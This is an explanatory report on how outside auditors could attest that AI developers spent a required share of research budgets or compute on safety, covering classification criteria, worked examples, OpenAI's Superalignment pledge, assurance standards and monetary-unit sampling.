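# Auditor competence and assurance standards for attesting AI safety spending

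## Attestation and the claim that safety money was spent

An attestation is a signed report in which an outsider states whether someone else's claim meets stated criteria. The most familiar example is a company audit, in which an accounting firm tests the figures managers publish, and investors who never see the ledgers rely on the firm's opinion. If a law required AI developers to spend a set share of their research budgets on safety, each developer would regularly have to claim that it had done so, and someone would have to attest to that claim. There is almost no direct evidence on who could do this well. Most of the available evidence comes from other fields in which outsiders certify technical spending.

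### The developer, the attester and the users

An attestation involves three parties. The developer claims a safety share, which is its reported safety spending divided by its total spending on AI research and development (R&D). The attester, which might be an accounting firm, a technical organisation or a public body, tests that number against the criteria, meaning the written rules on what counts as safety spending and how to measure it. The users act on the attester's report, and would include a regulator enforcing the spending rule as well as investors, rival developers and the public.

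The developer knows the most about where its money went and has the most to gain from overstating its safety spending. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on AI research, including $600 million on safety, and the law requires one third to go to safety. It is about $2.7 billion short. It can close the gap by doing more safety research or by relabeling existing work as safety research, which costs almost nothing. A spending rule therefore creates a new motive for misclassification, which means reporting money spent on other things as safety spending.

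Users are badly placed to catch this. The public learns about AI and its risks mainly from the companies themselves (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), and the Trump administration has encouraged those companies to police themselves on safety. Full publication would solve the problem in principle, but developers have reasons to refuse it, some of them good. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some safety-related information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give outsiders deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Similarly, the user of an attestation accepts an outsider's judgement in place of the records.

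A model by the economist Li Gan shows how much can depend on whether a developer's reported safety spending is true. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a developer that divides its compute (the working time of its AI chips) among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. In a scenario where full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance to 51 percent. Gan presents these figures as consequences of assumed risk judgements, not as estimates. The model also assumes that a regulator can observe how the developer uses its compute and enforce the allocation. Without that assumption, the developer can report the higher safety share while the risk stays the same.

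### Proposals for a safety share

Calls for a fixed share go back at least to October 2023, when prominent researchers published a paper asking companies and governments to put at least one third of their AI research and development funding into safety and ethical use. The paper came out a week before the first international AI Safety Summit. According to Insurance Journal, its authors included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and a Nobel laureate. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kahneman were among them. Earlier that year, OpenAI had made a narrower promise, to commit 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to safety work.

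In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy for it, published a more detailed scheme. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes several ways for the US government to slow the most advanced AI work, including minimum shares of compute for two uses. A developer would, for example, use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. It could instead donate the safety share to outside safety nonprofits. The safety minimum would start much lower, at around 5 percent, so that little would be lost even if companies in effect used all of it for capabilities. It would rise once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research without much capability progress.

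Third-party auditors with extensive access inside the companies would enforce both minimums. According to the proposal, a regulator would find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, because the company knows far more than the regulator and most research is probably a mixture of the two. Companies would therefore have to publish the results and code of all work done on the safety compute, apart from pre-approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that slipped capability research into this allocation would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The auditor could then mainly check whether the company had published the work.

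An auditor can attest that research was published much more easily than that it was safety research. But a company that must publish its experiments may keep its best production code out of them, which makes the safety work less relevant to the systems that matter. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this trade-off and describes an alternative it considers competitive, in which companies keep the research private while auditors verify that the compute went to safety and estimate how much any capability insights would be worth to the company. These auditors would need much more expertise and have far more room for error.

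*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), published in November 2026 by members of the same group, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports. The auditor must confirm that the compute it can see is used as claimed and that no other compute is hidden. These checks correspond to what financial auditors call classification and completeness. A developer could inflate its safety share by labelling other work as safety, which would fail the first check, or by leaving research out of the total, which would fail the second.

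Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company would produce such a report. For every job on its chips, the company logs who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. It converts different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capability and non-capability work, partly by AI classifier and partly by hand. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and short descriptions of a random sample of the projects it counted as non-capability work. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want the disclosure made through a channel that punishes misreporting, ideally one with real liability, such as the company's financial disclosures.

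These schemes count chip time, whereas the 2023 call was about money. An attester who checked only chip time would miss salaries, which are part of a research budget but do not appear in compute logs. An invoice for chips, however, does not show what the chips were used for. Anthropic's stock market filing, which Gan quotes, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Even if a law set the requirement in dollars, an attester would therefore still need the usage records to determine how much was spent on safety. Compute does leave good records, and Anthropic has called it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

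### Whether any law sets a share

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require a developer to spend a set share of its budget or compute on safety. Several American state laws instead require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes while arguing that transparency alone is no longer enough. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Illinois has a law on audits. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks but does not set a budget for doing so. At the US federal level, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not specify an amount of safety work.

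Advocates of a safety share write as though it has yet to be secured. ptd's forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (19 November 2026) calls for companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach a certain score on a capability index or, failing that, for governments to pressure them to do so. Dean and Larsen suggest putting compute disclosures in SB 53 frameworks first, because no dedicated legal channel exists. For now, anyone attesting to a safety share would be working under a contract or a voluntary pledge.

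### Anthropic's 6 percent

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published the nearest thing to a real safety share. It estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development driven by AI took about 12 percent in the same period. Both figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes them as a snapshot that would probably change if developers coordinated on slowing down.

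Wheatley reports that Anthropic described its measurement methods so that other developers could apply them. The percentage has nonetheless begun to circulate without them: EconoTimes repeated it with no account of what counted as safety work. For an attester the definition is most of the job. The illustrative disclosure in Dean and Larsen's proposal makes the point with numbers close to Anthropic's. Their imaginary company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research, and another 4 percent for safeguard classifiers, the programs that watch for misuse by customers. If the "other research" is all safety research, the same company can report any of these shares:

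| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4% |
| Other research | All research compute | 5.9% |
| Other research and safeguard classifiers | All research compute plus classifiers | 11.1% |

None of the three figures involves a false entry. The highest is nearly three times the lowest entirely because the criteria differ. A company would pass a 5 percent minimum with the second figure but fail it with the first.

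Precision is another difficulty, because an audit accurate enough to enforce a limit on a large quantity may be useless for enforcing a minimum on a small one. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could hold the error in a disclosure to about 6 percent even when a company is trying hard to mislead. Their estimate concerns a limit on capability research, the largest item in their example. If the 6 percent is a share of all compute, the error would exceed the imaginary company's entire safety research.

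Anthropic's estimate covers about a week, while a budget rule would presumably cover a year. Developers use compute unevenly, and long training runs raise the total while they last, so the choice of week can affect the figure. An attester would want to know who chose the week and whether they chose it before or after the company had seen the results.

Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics such as the ones Anthropic published. That would give outsiders a close view of the 6 percent figure. Attesting a metric requires more than monitoring it, because an attester also measures the number against fixed criteria and signs a conclusion for which others can hold the attester accountable.

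### Discovery and reporting

What would make such a signature worth having? The usual starting point in research on auditing is a definition that the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave in 1981, in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*. For DeAngelo, the quality of an audit is the joint probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor discovers an error in the client's accounts and also reports it. The joint probability is a product:

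P(discovers and reports) = P(discovers) × P(reports, given discovery)

An auditor needs competence to find errors, which means knowing where to look and being able to recognise them. The auditor also needs independence to report errors, because disclosing one may mean losing a client, a fee or future access.

Since the two probabilities multiply, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. An attester that finds one in five misclassified projects and reports nine-tenths of what it finds has a quality of 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 percent. Perfect independence would raise that only to 20 percent, while enough expertise to find half the errors would raise it to 45 percent. An accounting firm that can trace every payment but cannot read an experiment's code might have roughly these odds. A machine-learning group that spots mislabelled experiments at once but depends on the developer's goodwill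 for its next visit would have the opposite problem, because it would be good at finding errors but less likely to report them.

Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators are similar. It asks for expertise in assessing frontier models, including how evaluations go wrong, and for independence, which rules out holding equity in the company under evaluation. Its work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, shows that reporting can also be incomplete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, which is a different question from the safety share. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help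 other developers advance, so readers had little means of testing the conclusions. Financial audits also give readers a conclusion with little means of testing it, but those readers can rely on published standards, legal liability and a regulator that inspects the auditors.

The market judgement that DeAngelo refers to would be harder to form for safety spending. Investors eventually learn something about bad financial audits because companies with false accounts tend to run out of cash. No comparable event exposes a false safety share. The mislabelled experiment helps produce a better model, and users may never find out that the attester missed it. Reputation helps keep financial auditors honest, but it would have less effect on attesters of safety spending.

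An attester must first be competent enough to find misclassified spending, and then independent enough to report it. Liability for a wrong report and public oversight of auditors affect both, because they can punish an auditor who never looked as well as one who found an error and kept quiet. But recognising an error requires rules for classifying the spending. Established rules settle most cases in ordinary accounts, while those for AI research are still in draft. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply alike and that holds up when companies reframe their work to suit it. Until such criteria exist, two competent and honest attesters could examine the same project and reach opposite conclusions.

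## What counts as real safety spending

A report that a developer spent $1,040 million on safety contains at least five claims, and the developer can mislead readers even if only one of them is wrong. An accountant can check some of these claims from ordinary business records, but checking others requires knowing what a research project was for.

### The claims inside the figure

The most basic claim is that the developer paid the money, which means that a supplier exists, it delivered something, and the bank statement shows a transfer. The developer also claims that the amount is right. Checking this is mostly arithmetic for a salary or a grant. But a developer that runs experiments on its own chips gets no invoice for them, so it has to set a price for an hour of chip time itself and can choose a high one.

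An annual requirement adds a separate claim, that the spending belongs to the year in the report. A developer may reserve chips for three years, promise a grant in December and pay it in instalments, or pay a bonus in January for work its staff did in the autumn. A developer that is short of the requirement in December has an obvious reason to pull next year's costs forward.

The developer claims, too, that the money went on safety, which payment records alone cannot settle.

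The last claim is that the developer divided shared costs fairly. A training run, building or security team can serve several purposes. The imaginary company in Dean and Larsen's proposal uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers, but later trains on some of the output. Dean and Larsen count the compute that produced this training data, 2 percent of the company's total, as capability work. That compute also served paying customers, so a different rule could split it between the two categories or count it all as customer service.

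All of this also applies to total research spending, which a developer has reason to understate. Lifland notes that a company could use other companies' public models for its own AI research. It might record that expense as a software subscription.

An attester can confirm all of these claims without confirming that the work was any good or that the law changed anything. A developer could run the same safety evaluation ten thousand times, learn nothing after the first few, and truthfully report the cost as safety spending. A developer that already spent 12 percent on safety would meet a 10 percent requirement without doing anything new, and no ledger records what it would have spent without the law. The public probably cares more about the quality of the work and the effect of the law than about the accuracy of the figure, but a regulator or other researchers would have to assess them by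 other means. An attestation report should state plainly that it does not cover them, because readers who see a signature next to the word "safety" will otherwise tend to assume that it does.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and the law requires it to spend 10 percent of that on safety. It reports $1.04 billion in safety spending, $40 million more than required. An attester then corrects two of the entries.

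| $ million | As reported | After dividing the post-training run by chip time | After also pricing safety compute at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Compute for safety experiments | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Part of a post-training run | 240 | 80 | 80 |
| Outside grants | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Security | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,040 | 880 | 680 |
| Safety share | 10.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

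Post-training is the stage at which a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Suppose a post-training run cost $480 million, and the developer counted half of that as safety spending because half of the training examples dealt with harmful requests. Those examples were short and, according to the logs, used only one sixth of the chip time. If the criteria require the cost to be divided by chip time, $80 million qualifies and the safety share falls to 8.8 percent, below the legal minimum.

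The other correction is to the price of compute. The developer valued the compute for its safety experiments at $500 million, the list price a cloud company would charge a new customer. The chips cost the developer $300 million, and it used cost to calculate the $10 billion total. When safety spending and total spending are both measured at cost, the share is 6.8 percent.

The distortion came from mixing list prices with cost, so a developer can still use list prices if it uses them for all its compute. Suppose compute makes up $6 billion of the $10 billion, and the developer applies the same mark-up to all of it. Total spending becomes $14 billion, safety spending about $933 million, and the share 6.7 percent, which is almost what it was at cost.

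Every invoice in this example was genuine, so an attester who checked only the invoices would have passed a developer that fell short by almost a third. The developer could also have failed because of timing alone. If it promised its $50 million of grants in December but paid only $5 million before the year ended, and the criteria count payments, its reported total would drop to $995 million.

The security entry remains after both corrections only because the attester did not question it. The same security measures protect a model from people who would use it to do harm, which is arguably safety work, and from competitors, which is ordinary business.

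### Suitable criteria and three hard cases

The attester in the example applied two rules: divide a run by chip time, and price compute at cost. Someone has to write such rules in advance, because under professional standards an accountant can give an opinion on a claim only if suitable criteria exist for measuring it. ISAE 3000, the main international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial statements, gives five tests of whether criteria are suitable.

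Relevant criteria produce information that helps users make decisions. Complete criteria cover everything that could reasonably be expected to change those decisions, so safety spending rules that omit the price of compute are incomplete. Reliable criteria lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Criteria must also be free from bias and understandable to the people who will use the report.

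Criteria that do well on one test can do badly on another. Westover and Sheffield, who drafted a definition of capability work so that governments or companies could limit it, observe that they could meet their aims by counting everything an AI company does as capability work. That definition would be reliable and easy to understand, but it would put every developer's safety share at zero. They therefore make exceptions, including one for narrow safety work, which they suggest removing if disputes over it become too hard to settle. A law that set a minimum for safety spending would have to keep that exception, because without it no spending would count as safety spending.

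Training on human feedback is a hard case with a lot of money in it. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives this as an example of "our current techniques for aligning AI". Developers also use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that customers will pay for. Under Dean and Larsen's draft, any work with a positive effect on capabilities counts as capability work even if it also improves safety, so the whole run would probably drop out. In the worked example, with compute priced at cost, the safety share would be:

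- 8.4 percent if the developer gets credit for the full $240 million
- 6.8 percent if the criteria divide the run by chip time
- 6.0 percent if none of the run counts

Giving full credit makes the figure less relevant, because users who want to know about safety work would partly be reading about product development. Giving no credit is easy to apply consistently, but it leaves out the training that makes a model refuse to help with a weapon. Dividing by chip time looks the most defensible of the three. An attester could check the division if companies logged the code and datasets behind every research job, as Dean and Larsen want. Someone would still have to decide which examples concern safety, and there would be no way to use chip time to divide a single example that teaches a model to be both more accurate and less harmful.

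Interpretability research is hard to classify because its purpose and its later uses can differ. Researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, for instance to detect that a model is deceiving its users. The same knowledge can help people build better networks, and the designers of one new model architecture credited interpretability research with making their work possible. Suppose a safety team builds an interpretability tool in March, and in October its colleagues use the tool to find out why a new model is learning slowly. If the criteria classify work by its purpose, the March spending counts, but the main evidence of purpose is a project description that the developer wrote. If they classify work by its effects, the answer can change after the attester has signed. A more reliable rule might classify the cost of building the tool by what an expert could have foreseen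 in March, and charge each later use to the team that ran it. Usage logs would support the later charges, but an attester would need research experience to judge what an expert could have foreseen.

A similar dispute has already arisen outside accounting. Anthropic designed safeguards to limit how much its Claude Fable model helps with developing frontier language models, and named training pipelines and chip design among its examples of this work. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* asks what else qualifies, and what separates it from other AI research, including much technical safety work. Examples settle the clear cases, but a developer trying to reach a spending minimum would be relying on borderline ones.

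Idle chips are different because there is no research to classify. A developer might reserve a block of chips for its safety team and leave them unused for months. It did pay for them, in the right year and at the right price, and it could argue that spare capacity is part of the cost of safety work. But most large computing operations have some idle chips anyway, and a developer could label them a safety reserve at the end of the year. Dean and Larsen avoid this by reporting idle compute, including spares, downtime and new racks that have not started work, as a separate category. It makes up 7 percent of their imaginary company's compute, against 4 percent for research that is not capability work. If all of that research is safety research, counting idle chips as safety compute would bring the company's safety share to 11 percent. Excluding them from both safety compute and total compute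 would make it 4.3 percent. Excluding them is simple, neutral and easy to check. A developer that wanted credit for a reserve could show that it had set the chips aside in advance and that other teams could not take them back.

The existing drafts were written for limits on capability work, so they will not transfer directly to a spending requirement. Research can fall outside the capability category without being safety research, and Westover and Sheffield also exclude some narrow product development from that category. They treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which makes sense for a limit on compute but would fail the completeness test for a budget, because staff and outside grants make up $250 million of the $680 million in the worked example. They would also rather count harmless work as capability work than count capability work as harmless. That is prudent for a limit,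 but under a spending minimum it would deny credit for safety research that also improves the product, which may be the safety research that developers are most willing to do.

Dean and Larsen think the exact definition of capability work matters little as long as companies cannot get large capability gains from compute outside that category. But under a legal minimum for safety spending, the exact definition matters a great deal because it can determine whether a developer has broken the law.

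### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. OpenAI gave no criteria for what would count toward that pledge, and people have disagreed ever since about what it promised.

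One disagreement is about what the pledged fifth is a fifth of. The words "to date" limit it to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but the South China Morning Post presented the pledge as a fifth of the company's computing power. The difference between these readings grows as OpenAI uses more compute. Suppose it had secured 100 units by then, used 100 units in the first year, and doubled its use each year after that. Over four years it would use 1,500 units. A fifth of the original 100 units is 20, or 1.3 percent of the four-year total, while a fifth of the total is 300.

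Ten months after the announcement, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI had never given the team a clear way to calculate the amount. One source said the team did not know whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

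Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received close to 20 percent of the July 2023 compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than the promised share. Researchers could also request extra chips between budgets, but company leaders routinely turned the team down. By the time Kahn reported this, the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had reassigned the roughly 25 other members.

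Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to the article. But Leike had written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and Saunders (2024), a former member, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began, but none described a time when the team had its full share. Five said it got worse after Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said it had been there from the start.

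In July 2024, five members of the US Senate (2024) asked OpenAI whether it still planned to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it would dedicate. They left out two limits of the 2023 pledge, which covered the computing power OpenAI had secured by then and was for work on superintelligence. NDTV reported that OpenAI said it would keep its promise over multiple years. Altman added in a public post that the 20 percent was for safety efforts across the entire company.

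OpenAI's announcement partly supports Altman. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. It also said that the compute was for superintelligence alignment, and that the new team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. So OpenAI could fairly count other teams' work on superintelligence, but the announcement gives it little basis for counting every kind of safety work.

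In 2026, Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reported that the team had received much less, only about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. An old chip does less work in an hour than a new one, so if the estimate counts only hours, it overstates what the team got. Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". An attester would have to define that phrase before adding up the spending.

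There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team did not get a fifth of the compute, but whether OpenAI broke its pledge depends on how the pledge is read. Even 1 to 2 percent is consistent with a schedule that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. And if human-feedback training for commercial products counts as a safety effort, the company might have passed 20 percent long ago.

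An attester with access to the quarterly budgets and the refused requests could have measured the team's compute fairly easily. OpenAI could also have removed most of the ambiguity in 2023 by adding a few sentences that stated the base in chip-hours, a minimum for each year and which teams' work would count. Defining alignment research would have taken more work.

### Whether criteria must come first

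An attester is competent if it can find errors, and an error in reported safety spending is a departure from the criteria. So it seems nobody can be competent to attest to a safety share until someone has written the criteria. Until then, an expert who disputes a $240 million training cost disagrees with the developer but has not found an error.

Westover (2026) raises a related worry about safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so Westover expects the judgements to be unprincipled and the pressure to continue development to be strong. Companies would then carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". Classifying a finished project as safety spending is easier than predicting what a model will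 do, because an attester can read the code and see what the project produced. But the pressure to approve would be much the same, and without criteria an attester would have little to cite when refusing.

Criteria for what counts as safety spending can develop through practice. Dean and Larsen published their proposal quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail of it. They expect later regulation to be faster to write and more workable if companies have already built and tested a disclosure process. Each report would include sampled project descriptions and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. After a few rounds, outsiders could use these to see which classifications companies were relying on and write rules for them. Financial accounting developed in roughly this order. Accounting firms audited large American companies for decades before the profession began issuing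 national accounting rules in the 1930s, after the 1929 crash had exposed how freely companies could measure their own profits.

That history is also a reason for caution, since investors bore the cost of the years without rules. Developers would choose the first classifications, and their choices could become customary. If the earliest reports count half of every post-training run as safety spending, companies will have planned their budgets around that practice by the time legislators act. Dean and Larsen warn that a company with a target to meet can misclassify spending without explicit deception. They recommend that companies state in their reports that they are not passing off capability work as something else, which would at least give an attester a definite claim to test.

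Legislators may be able to set the required percentage before they define safety spending. Among the constant-share rules tested in Gan's model, committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little unless safety work also advances capability. Human-feedback training and interpretability both advance capability, and they are also among the hardest kinds of safety work to write criteria for.

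Attesters can therefore start work before the criteria are finished, but they should not sign an opinion that a developer met a legal minimum until then. In the meantime, they can carry out a list of agreed checks and report the findings without an opinion. They can also attest that a developer followed its own published definition, if they first judge that definition to be suitable. Anthropic's 6 percent estimate, which came with a description of the method, could be a candidate for either. In both cases, the developer would have to publish its definition along with the figure.

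## Levels of assurance and the standards behind them

Before an accountant attests to anything, the accountant and the client have to agree how much work the accountant will do. American professional standards let them choose an examination, a review or agreed-upon procedures. A developer reporting $1,040 million of safety spending could get a favourable-looking report from any of these, but the reports would justify very different amounts of confidence in the figure.

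### Examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures

An examination gives reasonable assurance. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents American audit firms, describes this as the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. Under the standards, reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and it isn't defined as a percentage.

The practitioner, the standards' term for whoever performs the engagement, first checks that the firm is independent, that suitable criteria exist and that the team can handle the subject. The developer puts its claim in writing. The practitioner then learns how the developer produces the figure and works out how it could be materially wrong, whether by accident or on purpose. For safety spending, one of the main risks would be that other research has been relabelled as safety research. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to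 examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) describes revisions under discussion that would usually have practitioners assess the risk of material misstatement separately for characteristics such as existence, completeness, valuation and classification. These characteristics are close to the separate claims within the $1,040 million figure.

The practitioner then tests the figure by reading contracts, recalculating totals, comparing the ledger with chip logs and examining a sample of projects. Near the end, the practitioner looks for later events that affect the figure, gets signed statements from management and judges whether any uncorrected errors are material.

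The report ends with a positive opinion on whether the subject matter is in accordance with the criteria "in all material respects", the wording given in Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*. For the developer in the example, it might read, "In our opinion, the reported safety spending of $1,040 million is in accordance with the criteria, in all material respects." If the practitioner finds a material error that the developer refuses to correct, the opinion becomes qualified or adverse. A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence may have to decline to give an opinion.

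In a variant called a direct examination, the practitioner measures the subject. *SSAE No. 21, Direct Examination Engagements* (2020), issued by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), introduced it for cases in which the client has not measured the subject and gives no written claim. An attester could use a direct examination to calculate a safety share from a developer's usage records, without starting from the developer's preferred number.

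A review gives limited assurance. The practitioner identifies where a material error is likely, asks questions, and runs analytical procedures, which compare figures to see whether they are consistent. Questions alone are not enough. The practitioner does much less to establish that the underlying information is reliable, and according to the Journal of Accountancy article, the proposed text would not require evidence that this information is accurate and complete.

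A reviewer of the $1,040 million might compare it with last year's total and with the number of safety staff. The $240 million entry for a post-training run would probably stand out. If the developer explained that half of the training examples dealt with harmful requests, the reviewer could find that plausible and stop there. An examiner should also check the chip logs for that entry, and would find the overstatement there.

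The conclusion of a review is worded negatively. Based on the objective in Deloitte's *AICPA Issues Revised Statement on Review Engagements* (2020), it might read, "Based on our review, we are not aware of any material modifications that should be made to the reported safety spending." The AICPA (2020) also requires the report to summarise the work done, and allows an adverse conclusion. The Center for Audit Quality warns that the public often misunderstands limited assurance, and that readers may mistake a review for something closer to an examination.

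The American review standard bars practitioners from reviewing compliance with a law. A practitioner could review a developer's reported spending figure, but would have to perform an examination to conclude that the developer had met a legal minimum.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and practitioner agree on a list of checks, the practitioner carries them out, and the report lists each check and its result. Under *AT-C 215 Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*, the practitioner gives neither an opinion nor a conclusion. A finding might read: "We compared 60 invoices with bank records. The amounts agreed for 59. The bank record for the remaining invoice showed a payment in January of the following year." The report also includes a warning that further procedures might have revealed other matters.

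Agreed-upon procedures suit factual checks that need little judgement. For example, an accountant could check the AI Futures Project's rule that companies publish the research done on safety compute by comparing a list of projects with a list of publications. The weakness is that readers have to decide whether the checks were the right ones. Specified users once had to accept responsibility for that, but a 2019 standard removed the requirement and allowed reports for general use, as Grant Thornton explains. A developer could now publish clean findings to readers who had no part in choosing the checks.

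Accountants also have a reason to like the arrangement. CAMICO, which insures accounting firms, described the older form of agreed-upon procedures as "all but bulletproof" for the firm performing them. A developer and a cautious accountant could easily agree on an engagement in which nobody concludes that the money was spent on safety.

### The standards in force and who may use them

The American rules are in numbered sections with the prefix AT-C. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the main international ones.

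| Standard | What it governs | Who may use it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-C 105 | All US attestation engagements | Certified public accountants in public practice | In force, revision proposed |
| AT-C 205 | US examinations of a client's written claim | As above | In force, revision proposed |
| AT-C 210 | US reviews | As above | In force, revision proposed |
| AT-C 215 | US agreed-upon procedures | As above | In force, minor amendments proposed |
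| ISAE 3000 (Revised) | International assurance on subjects other than past financial statements | Accountants, and others who meet equally demanding ethics and quality rules | In force |
| ISRS 4400 (Revised) | International agreed-upon procedures | Firms under the IAASB's quality rules or equally demanding ones | In force |
| ISSA 5000 | International assurance on sustainability information | As for ISAE 3000 | Takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 |

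The proposed effective date for the American revisions is 15 June 2029, although firms could apply them earlier, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* (2026). Comments closed on 30 June 2026 with 23 responses (AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability*, 2026), and the trade magazine The Accountant reported that the standards board expected to adopt the changes in 2027.

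Attestations for a publicly listed developer may have to follow different standards. The AICPA (2026) limits its attestation standards to private entities and to engagements that do not have to follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101* also applies to certified public accountants. A safety spending law would have to specify which standards apply to listed developers, or companies subject to the same spending minimum could end up with attestations under different rules.

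Under either American set of standards, a group of machine-learning researchers cannot issue the report without a licensed accountant, however well it understands the research. ISAE 3000 shares much of its content with the American standards, since the AICPA based AT-C 105, 205 and 210 on it, according to Journal of Accountancy. But ISAE 3000 also allows a technical organisation to issue the report if the organisation's rules on ethics and quality control are as demanding as those for accounting firms. Few small research groups are likely to have such rules.

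All of these standards require competence but define it slightly differently. AT-C 105, which governs all the American engagements, requires the team, together with any outside specialists, to have the skills to do the work and issue a suitable report. The PCAOB standard requires adequate knowledge of the subject. ISAE 3000 requires the person in charge to have extensive training and practice in assurance, and to understand the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion. For agreed-upon procedures under ISRS 4400, the team needs only the skills to perform the listed checks, which may be a much narrower set.

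ISSA 5000 requires the engagement leader to be competent in sustainability as well as assurance. It would cover a safety share only if the developer or the law treated the figure as sustainability information, which seems implausible. It is more useful as a model for a standard on AI spending, which could likewise require competence in AI research. The IAASB wrote ISSA 5000 in about two years, for a subject in which both accountants and scientists do assurance work.

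None of these standards requires auditors to pass an examination in the subject or to find errors at a minimum rate. The firm accepting the work judges whether its own team is competent, which gives it wide discretion when the subject is AI research.

### Materiality and sampling

An error is material if it would change what a user of the report decides. In the worked example, the regulator's decision depends on whether safety spending reached $1,000 million. The developer reported $1,040 million, so the tolerable error is $40 million.

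Auditors often test a ledger by monetary-unit sampling, which treats each dollar as a separate unit. The attester lists the reported safety spending by project or invoice, picks a random starting dollar, selects dollars at a fixed interval after it, and tests the whole project or invoice that each selected dollar belongs to. Any item larger than the interval is certain to be selected. Among smaller items, a $10 million project is ten times as likely to be selected as a $1 million project.

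Suppose E million dollars of the $1,040 million is misclassified. One randomly chosen dollar misses the misclassified spending with probability 1 − E/1,040. After n choices, the chance of having missed it every time is roughly:

P(no errors found) = e^(−n × E / 1,040)

For 95 percent confidence, this chance should be no more than 5 percent when E equals the tolerable error. Since e^(−3.0) is about 0.05, the exponent has to reach 3.0, which gives the sample size:

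n = 3.0 × 1,040 / 40 = 78

The interval is about $13.3 million. If all 78 selections are clean, the attester can be 95 percent confident that the misclassified spending is less than $40 million. If one selected item smaller than the interval is wholly misclassified, the upper limit rises to about $63 million, and the attester has to extend the sample or ask for a correction.

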